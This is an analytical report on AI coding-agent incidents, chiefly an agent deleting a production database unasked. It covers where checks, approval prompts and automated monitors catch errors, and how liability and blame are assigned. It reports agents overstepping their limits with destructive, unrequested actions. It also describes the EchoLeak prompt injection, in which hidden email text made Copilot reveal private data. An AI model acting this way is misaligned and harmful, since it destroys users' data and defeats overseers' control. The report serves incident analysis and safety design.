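| The user's request | Summary only ("a routine task") | None |
| Instructions to the agent | A few rules, as quoted by the agent | Only that Kiro asks for authorisation by default |
| Reasoning before the act | None | One phrase, from anonymous sources |
| What the tools had shown the agent | None | None |
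| The command | Yes, with the token removed | None |
| Model and version | Model yes, version of Cursor no | None |
| The agent's permissions | Detailed but disputed | "Broader than expected" |
| How the tool handled the command | Detailed, from Railway | None |
| Changes made afterwards | Detailed, from Railway | Brief |

The PocketOS case is unusually well documented, but almost all the detail concerns the safeguards. The rows needed to tell a misunderstanding from a planning error are nearly empty. This may be one reason people publicly arguing about such accidents turn so quickly to permissions and backups, which outsiders can check.

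Ezell and colleagues ran into the same problem with EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal a user's private data, and Microsoft fixed the weakness. Ezell and colleagues couldn't tell from the public reports whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden text for the user's request, or had recognised it as malicious and obeyed anyway. They wanted the logs, the model's reasoning and Microsoft's record of the change to settle this and to judge whether the fix was adequate.

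Liu and Chen (2026), in *OOM-RL II*, offer a precise test of what a set of records can settle. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the records, $\mathcal{M}$ the assumptions used to interpret them, and $\mathcal{H}(\mathcal{E};\mathcal{M})$ all the histories consistent with both. If there is at least one such history, the records settle a claim $C$ only if

$$C(h_1)=C(h_2)\quad\text{for all } h_1,h_2\in\mathcal{H}(\mathcal{E};\mathcal{M}).$$

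Records can settle a claim about an incident only if the claim comes out the same way in every history that could have produced those records. Liu and Chen applied this idea to a share-trading system that AI agents had helped to build, which performed poorly for several months in 2026. The system's code and settings had changed during that time, and nobody had recorded which version produced each recommendation. Liu and Chen could establish how the account had performed, but they could not identify a unique technical cause.

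If Crane's and Railway's statements are accurate where they agree, the PocketOS records establish that the agent deleted a production volume with an account-wide token, and that nobody had asked it to. It remains unclear what the agent believed about the volume. Railway's tools may have labeled the volume "production" and the agent ignored the label, there may have been no label, or the agent may have copied the wrong code. Each of these would have led to the same command and the same nine-second deletion.

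Liu and Chen point out that even perfect records wouldn't show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. To find out, investigators would have to restore the staging environment and run the agent again.

Investigators would also have to act quickly. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic normally kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, and that some business customers could arrange for it to keep none. On the 30-day schedule, a log from 24 April would be gone by the end of May. They recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending it if somebody reports an incident, or setting a longer period from the start if the agent handles money or other people's accounts. They suggest putting a redacted version in the incident report and reserving the full one for investigators, because the logs contain private information.

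Public databases can't fill the gap. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page summarises the PocketOS deletion from press reports, so it contains no more of the agent's log than those reports did. Counting entries would also be a poor way to compare agents. Dekker and Pitzer cite a Finnish study of construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991, in which a lower number of reported incidents was associated with a higher death rate (a correlation of −0.82). A company's agents may be absent from a database because they are safe, or because its engineers restore the backups and don't report the incidents.

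## Choosing where to put checks

When a company learns which stage caused a harmful run, it will probably want to add a check at that stage. This is often sensible, but a check somewhere else may prevent more harm. For the three histories of the deletion, the common checks would work as follows:

| Check | Misread "old" | Bulk deletion in whichever database is open | Wrong identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
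| Agent asks what "old" means | Yes, if it notices the ambiguity | No | No |
| Reviewer approves the plan | Only if the plan reveals the misreading | Yes | No, the plan is sound |
| Tool compares the call with the plan | No | No | Yes |
| Agent can open only the test database | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A check on a call's arguments can compare them with a required format or with the plan. A format check would miss the wrong identifier, because the live database's identifier is valid. Comparing the call with the plan would catch that error but not the bulk deletion, because the deletion call does exactly what the plan says.

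Limits on damage work at whichever stage the error began. Besides restricting which database the agent can open, the company could cap the number of records one call can delete, or delay permanent deletion, as Railway now does. But some jobs need the live database, and an agent can do harm without exceeding its permissions. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners describe agents that stayed inside the permitted workspace but did more than they were asked.

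### A sensible plan for the wrong goal

A reviewer usually checks whether a plan will achieve its goal safely. If the agent has misread "old" as "inactive", its careful plan to delete inactive accounts can pass this check, because the error is in the goal.

Seeing the developer's original message helps, but may not be enough. A plan to "remove old customers" seems to match a request to "clear out the old test customers", and even the developer might approve it, because she reads "old" in her own sense. The plan should describe its effects specifically enough to distinguish the two meanings, such as "delete 4,200 customers from the live database, all of whom paid an invoice last month".

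Approval prompts often don't show what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. Weak user review contributed to the damage in 105 reports. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files.

### What people catch when they review

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) asked 248 people to oversee an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making payments. Three of the agent's plans were correct and three had flaws. About half the participants could read the plans but not edit them. Averaged over the tasks, these people distrusted about 13% of both the flawed and the correct plans, so their judgments didn't distinguish good plans from bad.

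The flaws were fairly subtle, and one flawed plan still led to the right result about three quarters of the time. The participants were paid online workers with little at stake. Letting them edit the plans slightly improved one flawed plan, but it lowered the average quality of the three correct plans from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on a five-point scale, and it took more mental effort.

People also miss errors in finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect without any visible sign. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

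Most of them checked the code, but often not in a way that could reveal the problem. For example, one billing function ignored refunds. A test with a refund would show this, but rerunning the example supplied with the task would not. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average when they caught a defect and 5.8 when they missed it. For the clean-up, a check as targeted as the refund test would be to look up a few of the customers on the deletion list.

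An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, but it may reject too much good work. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), one method caught 76% and 80% of the defective patches from two coding agents, but also rejected 66% and 67% of the good ones. When reviewers received the official test results, five of six improved on both measures, and two judged all 122 patches correctly. A company could give its plan reviewer comparable evidence by first running the deletion on a copy of the database.

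These three experiments concern flawed plans and faulty code, and none measured harm. They also didn't test good plans based on a misread request, which may be harder to catch.

### What clarifying questions catch and cost

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, removed or blurred information in 48 computer tasks. They ran five models in four harnesses, the software that manages a model's context and tools, for a total of 20,160 runs. With complete instructions, agents finished the task without breaking its rules in 76.5% of runs. Here are the results when information was missing:

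| Missing information | Success (%) | Estimated success if users answered the agents' questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context, such as which data source to use | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Constraints on what the agent may do | 0.0 | 3.2 |

For each run in which an agent asked a question, Huang and colleagues substituted the average result of the same system with complete instructions, rather than having someone answer. This assumes that one question gets the agent all the information it needs, so the real gains would probably be smaller. When the instructions left out the goal, answers would also add about 17,800 tokens per run, largely because the agents could then do the work.

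The last row matters most for preventing harm. Without the constraints, agents completed 77.5% of the tasks but followed the intended rules in only 4.7% of runs. They could finish without knowing the rules, which may be why they rarely asked about them. A coding agent might likewise ask what "old" means but not whether the live database is off limits. In three of the four harnesses, agents asked a question in about one in ten runs with unclear instructions.

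In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents changed the wrong thing, a measure closer to harm. They based 69 tasks on real incidents and documented software behavior, and varied the wording of the instructions. When the instruction named its target exactly, the agent affected a wrong object in 9.6% of the runs in which it acted. When the reference was vague, such as "the old one", it did so in 75.1%.

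Agents asked more questions when the target was unclear, but the possible damage barely changed how often they acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs on a contained system and 64.0% on a shared or production system where the mistake would be irreversible. How often a model asked also depended on the harness, the software around it. One model asked in 31.8% of runs in one harness and 10.5% in another. Most of the models were small and some of the services were imitations, so the rates may not hold for the strongest current agents.

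Questions can help an agent complete a task, but each one interrupts someone and delays the work, and too many make users lose confidence in the agent. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) let agents question a simulated user who knew the missing details. On one set of tasks, the share that an agent solved at least once in three attempts rose by 11 to 42 percentage points. GPT-5.2 asked too often, while Gemini models asked too rarely. Pu and colleagues also found that vague wording could be worse than missing information, because agents made confident assumptions about what the words meant. "Old" is vague in this way, so an agent may need an instruction to state its interpretation and wait for an answer before it deletes anything.

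### Approving commands and limiting damage

Many coding agents ask a person to approve each risky command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary approval prompts. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that, for this reason, sending more requests to a person can make a check less safe.

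Anthropic also studied real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is rare evidence about harm in ordinary use, but the comparison wasn't controlled, so the two groups of sessions may have differed in other ways. In addition, a model graded the harm, and Anthropic was promoting its own product.

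The automated check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The agent therefore can't influence its decision by claiming that the developer meant inactive customers. But the check also doesn't receive tool output showing that the session is open on the live database. It might still block the bulk deletion, because under its rules a vague request isn't enough permission for a destructive command.

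In an early test, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. If such errors were independent, a run with 50 checked calls would have about an 18% chance of at least one, though the agent can usually continue another way. The check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classed something the user had said as permission.

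Anthropic's developers distinguish between an agent that understands the goal but oversteps and one that misjudges what its action will affect. They block the action in both cases, so the check doesn't depend on knowing which error occurred.

### Where errors enter long runs

Few studies compare many kinds of check on the same failures. Wang and colleagues did this in November 2026 for their 95 failed runs from six agent systems. They used a language model to read the logs, find where each failure began, and list every type of control that could have observed the error and acted on the affected part of the system.

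Errors usually began early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. Of the 95 errors, 34 began while an agent was carrying out a step, 24 while it was planning, 13 when the task was being set up, and 24 at other points. But an error that begins during execution isn't necessarily an execution error. When all 95 were classified by kind, 40 were wrong decisions made with adequate information, 25 were fabrications, 10 were misread or overlooked observations, and only 7 came from the interface with tools.

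Ten of the set-up errors were coordination failures. Typically, a manager agent gave its team a garbled or different task, and the team could then work sensibly on a question the user had not asked.

| Control | Runs it could have reached | Runs where it was the most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads evidence the agent didn't use | 70 | 11 |
| Written task contract, fixed at the start | 64 | 17 |
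| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 41 | 17 |
| Rule for ending stalled runs | 38 | 14 |
| Recording the source of every stored fact | 36 | 20 |
| Human review | 31 | 0 |
| Rules on permitted actions | 30 | 3 |

A task contract sets out the goal, what is outside it, and what the agent may do. For the clean-up, it might restrict the agent to dummy records in the test database. A planner, a reviewer and a deletion tool could all use the contract, which may explain why it addresses so many errors.

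Something flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response in any run fully removed the error, usually because the agent made a new plan based on the same false belief. Returning the agent to its state before the error would have corrected the error in 35 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated the error.

These counts show which controls could have reached an error. Wang and colleagues didn't rerun the systems with the controls in place, so we don't know which ones would have prevented the failure. The counts also come from failed tasks rather than harmful runs. Permission rules would probably rank higher among harmful runs, because they can prevent damage even when the agent's answer is wrong.

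### One hundred harmful runs

Suppose a company compares three checks on 100 harmful runs, of which 40 began as misunderstandings, 45 as planning errors and 15 as execution errors. Clarifying questions catch 60% of the misunderstandings. Plan review catches 30% of the misunderstandings and 70% of the planning errors. Permission limits stop half the runs in every group.

| Check | Misunderstandings stopped | Planning errors stopped | Execution errors stopped | Total |
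|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions | 24 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Plan review | 12 | 31.5 | 0 | 43.5 |
| Permission limits | 20 | 22.5 | 7.5 | 50 |

Permission limits prevent more harm than plan review does, even though planning is the most common source of harm. The best check therefore need not be at the stage where the error occurred. Plan review would prevent more harm only if it caught more than 84% of planning errors, and even 70% seems optimistic given the results of He and colleagues.

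The company can also combine checks. If their misses were independent, plan review and permission limits would together stop about 72 runs, and all three checks about 80. But Wang and colleagues point out that the chance of two checks both missing an error is

$$\Pr(M_1)\,\Pr(M_2 \mid M_1),$$

where $M_1$ and $M_2$ are misses by the first and second check. The second factor will be high if both checks rely on the same misleading summary.

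False alarms also matter. If the 100 harmful runs were among 10,000 in total and plan review wrongly rejected 10% of the harmless plans, it would stop 990 harmless runs and prevent 43.5 harmful ones, or about 23 harmless runs stopped for each harmful one prevented. That may be acceptable for deletions but not for routine edits. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends stronger monitoring where the stakes are high, the action is hard to reverse, or the agent has a wide range of tools.

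### When the attribution is wrong

Suppose the company sorts its 100 runs with a scheme that has no category for misread requests, so it labels all 40 misunderstandings as planning errors. It then counts 85 planning errors and expects plan review to stop 59.5 runs, so it chooses plan review over permission limits. But plan review still stops only 43.5 runs. Mislabeling 17 of the 40 misunderstandings would be enough to change the choice.

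The Who&When benchmark may contain an example. Wang and colleagues searched its 58 longer logs and found that 26 ended when the model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of the 25, the benchmark labels a different agent as responsible, most often the web surfer. That agent may have made an error earlier, but a team that relied on the labels could add checks on web browsing and never fix the crash.

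One automatic diagnosis is too unreliable to decide where to put a check, since even the best models tested usually picked the wrong step in long logs. Totals over many runs can be more useful, but only if the mistakes roughly cancel out. They won't if the method finds late errors more easily than early ones, as GPT-4o did on Magentic-One logs. The company would then count too few misunderstandings and might spend its money on argument checks. It can look for this bias by having people label a sample of the same runs by stage.

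Permission limits stop half of every group in this example, so their estimate doesn't change with the labels. That makes them a good first choice when the attribution is doubtful. The company can then test other checks directly by replaying its harmful runs in a copy of its systems with each check switched on. It should also replay a sample of harmless runs to see how many each check would block.

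## Which people and companies answer for the failure

Customers who lost their records can't tell whom to ask for compensation just from knowing that the failure occurred at the planning stage. Suppose one company trained the model behind the coding agent, another built and sells the agent, a third hosts the databases, and the developer who typed the request works for the software company. The model wrote the bulk-deletion plan, but the agent company wrote the standing instructions it followed. The host let a single command erase thousands of records, and the software company gave the agent access to the live database. Any of these companies could have prevented the loss by acting differently, and if the agent misread "old", the developer could also have prevented it by wording the request more clearly.

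### The problem of many hands

When many people contribute to a computer system, it can be hard to tell who is to blame for the harm it does. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands and described it at four levels: nobody in a software company makes every decision about a program, separate groups of engineers write its parts, the program relies on other programs, and the hardware can fail too.

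*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, extends the idea to machine learning. Different people define the task, collect the data, choose a model, evaluate it and monitor it after release. Many companies also start from a general-purpose model that someone else trained. If that model causes harm in a particular use, its maker may share the blame for not saying what it was suitable for, and the company that used it for not checking. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing such harm as a technical problem that people can work on.

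Nissenbaum also warned that people would blame the computer and overlook whoever built or ran it. She compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Railway's chief executive came close to doing this when he attributed the PocketOS deletion to a "rogue customer AI".

Society can also hold someone accountable who didn't directly cause the harm. Cooper and colleagues, drawing on the political scientist Mark Bovens, say the reason may be that this person or company can pay or can explain what happened. For example, the agent company may be the only one that can explain the agent's standing instructions, even if someone else made the decisive error.

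### The moral crumple zone

When many people share responsibility for an accident, the person closest to it may get most of the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, a human with limited control over events takes the blame, which protects the technology.

One of her examples is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand. One of them raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. When the nose was extremely high, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the warning started again. The French investigators discussed the pilots' training and the feedback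 they received as well as their actions, but American headlines focused on the pilots.

The rules for certifying autopilots had partly determined in advance what the failure would be attributed to. Under the US standard that Elish describes, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. The autopilot had met that standard, so only the pilots could have failed. The choice of what counts as normal similarly affects what counts as a cause under the Halpern–Pearl definition.

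An approval prompt could make a software developer a crumple zone, meaning she takes the blame for a failure she had little control over. If she had clicked "approve" on the deletion, the company that makes the agent could reply that a human authorised it. But Anthropic's experiment showed that people rarely catch a dangerous command at such a prompt.

Elish doesn't argue that operators are blameless, and she chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how common the pattern is. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, which gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, and by the time the public heard of the accidents, investigators had already assigned fault to the manufacturer. After the Tempe crash, by contrast, the police chief soon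 said that Uber was probably not at fault, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

### Experiments on public blame

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad and Levine, 2020) reports five experiments on how people divide blame between humans and machines that share control of a car. Participants read about hypothetical crashes that killed pedestrians. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who was supposed to correct the main driver's errors. In some cars the main driver was a human and the second was a machine, and in others the roles were reversed. In the most important version, both made an error, because the main driver failed to swerve and the second driver failed to step in. Participants rated how much they blamed the human and the machine, or the company that made it, on a 100-point scale.

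| Experiment | Participants in the analysis | Extra blame for the human (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Short description | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2. Short description, compared with cars that have one driver | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3. Choice between killing one person and killing five | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4. Realistic newspaper article | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5. Same as 4, with a nationally representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

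The human got more blame in all five experiments, but the difference was very small in the most representative sample (95% interval: about 1 to 4 points). Experiments 4 and 5 had the same design, so differences between their participants probably explain most of the drop from 10.7 points to 2.6. The result for experiment 3 is also fragile, because the 2018 preprint, Awad, Levine and colleagues' *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, reported no difference in that experiment.

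According to the preprint, people mainly blamed whichever driver wrongly took over, whether human or machine. When a machine wrongly took over from a human who was driving correctly, the machine's average rating was 84 and the human's was 19. When a human wrongly took over from a machine, the human's was 87 and the machine's was 16. People blamed the machine less only when a human had also made an error. A machine that was driving got a rating of 57 if its supervisor was human and 68 if its supervisor was another machine, although it had done the same thing in both cases.

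Awad and Levine conclude that juries may be too lenient with manufacturers when both drivers err, and that national safety rules may work better than lawsuits. A gap of 2.6 points is weak support for these conclusions. Jurors also hear evidence and arguments about a real death, whereas these participants read a short text about an imagined one.

Other experiments raise a clearer concern about fairness. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, asked 250 people about a car that suddenly told its driver to take over just before a crash. Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less able to prevent the crash, but they didn't shift any blame to the car or its maker. They blamed drivers whose minds had wandered about as much as drivers who were reading the news, though those who read are arguably more responsible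 for being distracted.

*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021), by contrast, found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers for mistakes, however difficult the situation. These results are compatible if people judge a machine harshly when it acts alone but more leniently when a human was supposed to be watching it. If so, a company could reduce its share of the blame by adding a human supervisor, even one who can't prevent accidents. All of these experiments concern cars, and nobody seems to have repeated them with people who approve a software agent's commands.

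### When nobody can prove which part failed

Courts have long dealt with harm whose exact source is unknown. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, and a pellet hit his eye. The companion couldn't prove whose gun it came from. The California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he had not caused the injury, and held both liable because neither could. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from surgery with an injured shoulder. Because he had been unconscious, the same court required the doctors and nurses in charge of him to explain what had happened.

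The hunters' case resembles a deletion that either the planner or the executor could have caused, when the log doesn't show which one did. But both hunters had been careless, so customers using the same argument would probably have to show that the model company and the agent company had both been negligent. That is difficult without the companies' internal records.

Lawmakers have been writing newer rules on liability and on reporting accidents. This was their status on 5 December 2026:

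| Rules | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Compensation for harm from defective products | Covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Easier proof in negligence claims about AI | Withdrawn in October 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Safety, logging and cooperation between suppliers | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
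| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Includes reporting of serious incidents | Applies since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Includes incident reports by frontier developers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Includes incident reports by large frontier developers | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| SAFE AI Act (US) | Includes developer liability for unintended actions | Discussion draft |

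### The EU's Product Liability Directive

Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), an injured person has to prove that a product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. She doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. Software counts as a product, and it is defective if it doesn't provide the safety people are entitled to expect, so she shouldn't need to show whether an agent misunderstood, planned badly or made an execution error.

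Several rules help with proof:

- Once she has made a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a relevant safety law or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
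- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. The recitals of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) give the example of a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system to prove the cause. She can rely on the last rule without explaining them.

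If a defective component makes the whole product defective, the victim can claim the full amount from either the component's maker or the company that built it into the product. She doesn't have to attribute the harm to one component, but the companies may still dispute the attribution later, when they try to recover money from each other. A component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the product's design or from the other manufacturer's instructions. A model company could therefore argue that its model worked properly and that the agent company should have added a database check.

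The directive also protects victims from one effect of the moral crumple zone. A manufacturer's liability doesn't fall when someone else's act also contributed to the harm, so the manufacturer of a defective car would owe a pedestrian's family just as much if the safety driver was distracted. But a court can reduce compensation if the injured person was at fault. A user who approved the command that harmed him might therefore receive less, or nothing.

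For software agents, the biggest limitation is that only people can claim, not companies, and they can't claim for the loss of data used for professional purposes. This excludes the software company's customer database and bookings like those lost in the PocketOS deletion. Someone whose agent erased her family photographs could claim, but she may have no financial loss if she can restore them from a backup for free.

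Missing logs are another problem. The recitals allow a court to presume a defect if a product lacks a logging function that the law requires, but the AI Act's logging rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. A company also can't disclose a log it routinely deleted after 30 days. The claimant would then probably have to rely on the rule about excessive difficulty.

The directive takes effect through national laws, and not every country was on schedule. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), three countries had finished by late summer (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve had draft laws, and five had made no known public progress. The drafts also differ, with Finland and Sweden proposing less demanding wording for when proof is too difficult, which might help claimants there.

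### Negligence claims and the AI Act

A business that loses data would usually have to sue for negligence or breach of contract. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made negligence claims easier by lowering the evidence requirements, letting courts request evidence from AI providers and presuming causation under certain conditions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The Commission thought governments were unlikely to agree on it. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page records that one of the Parliament's committees called the proposal premature and unnecessary. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) dates the official notice of withdrawal to 6 October 2025.

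The AI Act is mainly about safety, but some of its rules should make attribution easier. Companies that provide high-risk systems, such as AI for hiring decisions, will have to build in logging and keep the logs they control for at least six months. They will also need written agreements with their suppliers that cover information sharing and technical access. A business that puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system, or substantially changes it, normally takes over the provider's duties. An ordinary coding agent probably isn't high-risk, so these rules might not have made the deletion easier to attribute.

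Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI covered by existing product safety laws.

The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious property damage, normally within 15 days. They must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This stops a company from repairing the agent before anyone can test which stage failed. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. The reporting duty is in a later chapter, so it formally applies already.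 But the postponed sections contain the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, so the duty probably has little effect until those rules apply.

Which regulator supervises an AI system can also depend on whether the same company or group made the underlying model. According to Orrick, the EU's AI Office will receive the incident reports when one company, or companies in the same group, made both a general-purpose model and the system based on it. If a company builds an agent on another firm's model, a national authority will usually be in charge, and it may need information from a model company that it doesn't supervise.

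### Reporting and liability in the United States

California and New York require companies that develop frontier models to report incidents. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) lists deadlines of 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, where the law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

These reports are unlikely to help with most failures of software agents. California's list of critical safety incidents mainly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers to get around controls. The loss of a small company's customer records wouldn't qualify. The laws also don't entitle an injured person to compensation.

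The SAFE AI Act, a draft before Congress, would go further by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). If the software company's customers count as third parties, they could claim from the model company without first working out which stage failed. But the word "unintended" could cause disputes, because the model's developer didn't intend the deletion in any of the three histories, while the agent did intend to remove the live records when it misread "old". The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start only 18 months after it became law.

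### Investigation without blame

Aviation has a separate process for learning from accidents. Under the international rules, known as Annex 13, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. In the United States, nobody can use an NTSB accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Lawyers can use the underlying facts, such as recorded speeds, but they have to make their own case about the cause.

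Pilots and air traffic controllers can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise them for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days, though this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

Lawsuits and no-blame reporting bring out different information. A court can force a company to hand over logs and design documents, but usually only after somebody has suffered harm and sued. The prospect of a lawsuit can also discourage engineers from writing down what they think went wrong. No-blame reporting is better at revealing near misses. Suppose an engineer notices that the monthly clean-up has run for a year without checking which database is open. Nobody has lost anything, so nobody will sue, and the engineer has little reason to report the problem if she might be fired for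 it.

Aviation shows that lawsuits and safety investigations can coexist if courts and investigators share the recorded facts and the investigators' analysis stays out of court. For AI agents, this would mean giving both the run logs. Keeping the analysis out of court matters mainly for the people who chose the language model's permissions, wrote its instructions or ignored earlier warnings, because they, unlike the model, might hide evidence for fear of a lawsuit.

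The separation isn't perfect, because reports that stay out of court can still influence public opinion. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause in Tempe, and a reader could easily take that to mean she was to blame. Elish notes that, through official accident reports, such perceptions can affect formal decisions about who is accountable.

Under the new reporting laws, a company reports to an authority that may also be able to penalise it, so it has a reason to say as little as possible. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, which may make companies more candid but also keeps other developers from learning the details.

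The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates transport accidents, but no equivalent body investigates failures of software agents. When an agent deletes a company's data, that company and the suppliers it might sue usually investigate, and each has a reason to blame a stage that someone else was responsible for.
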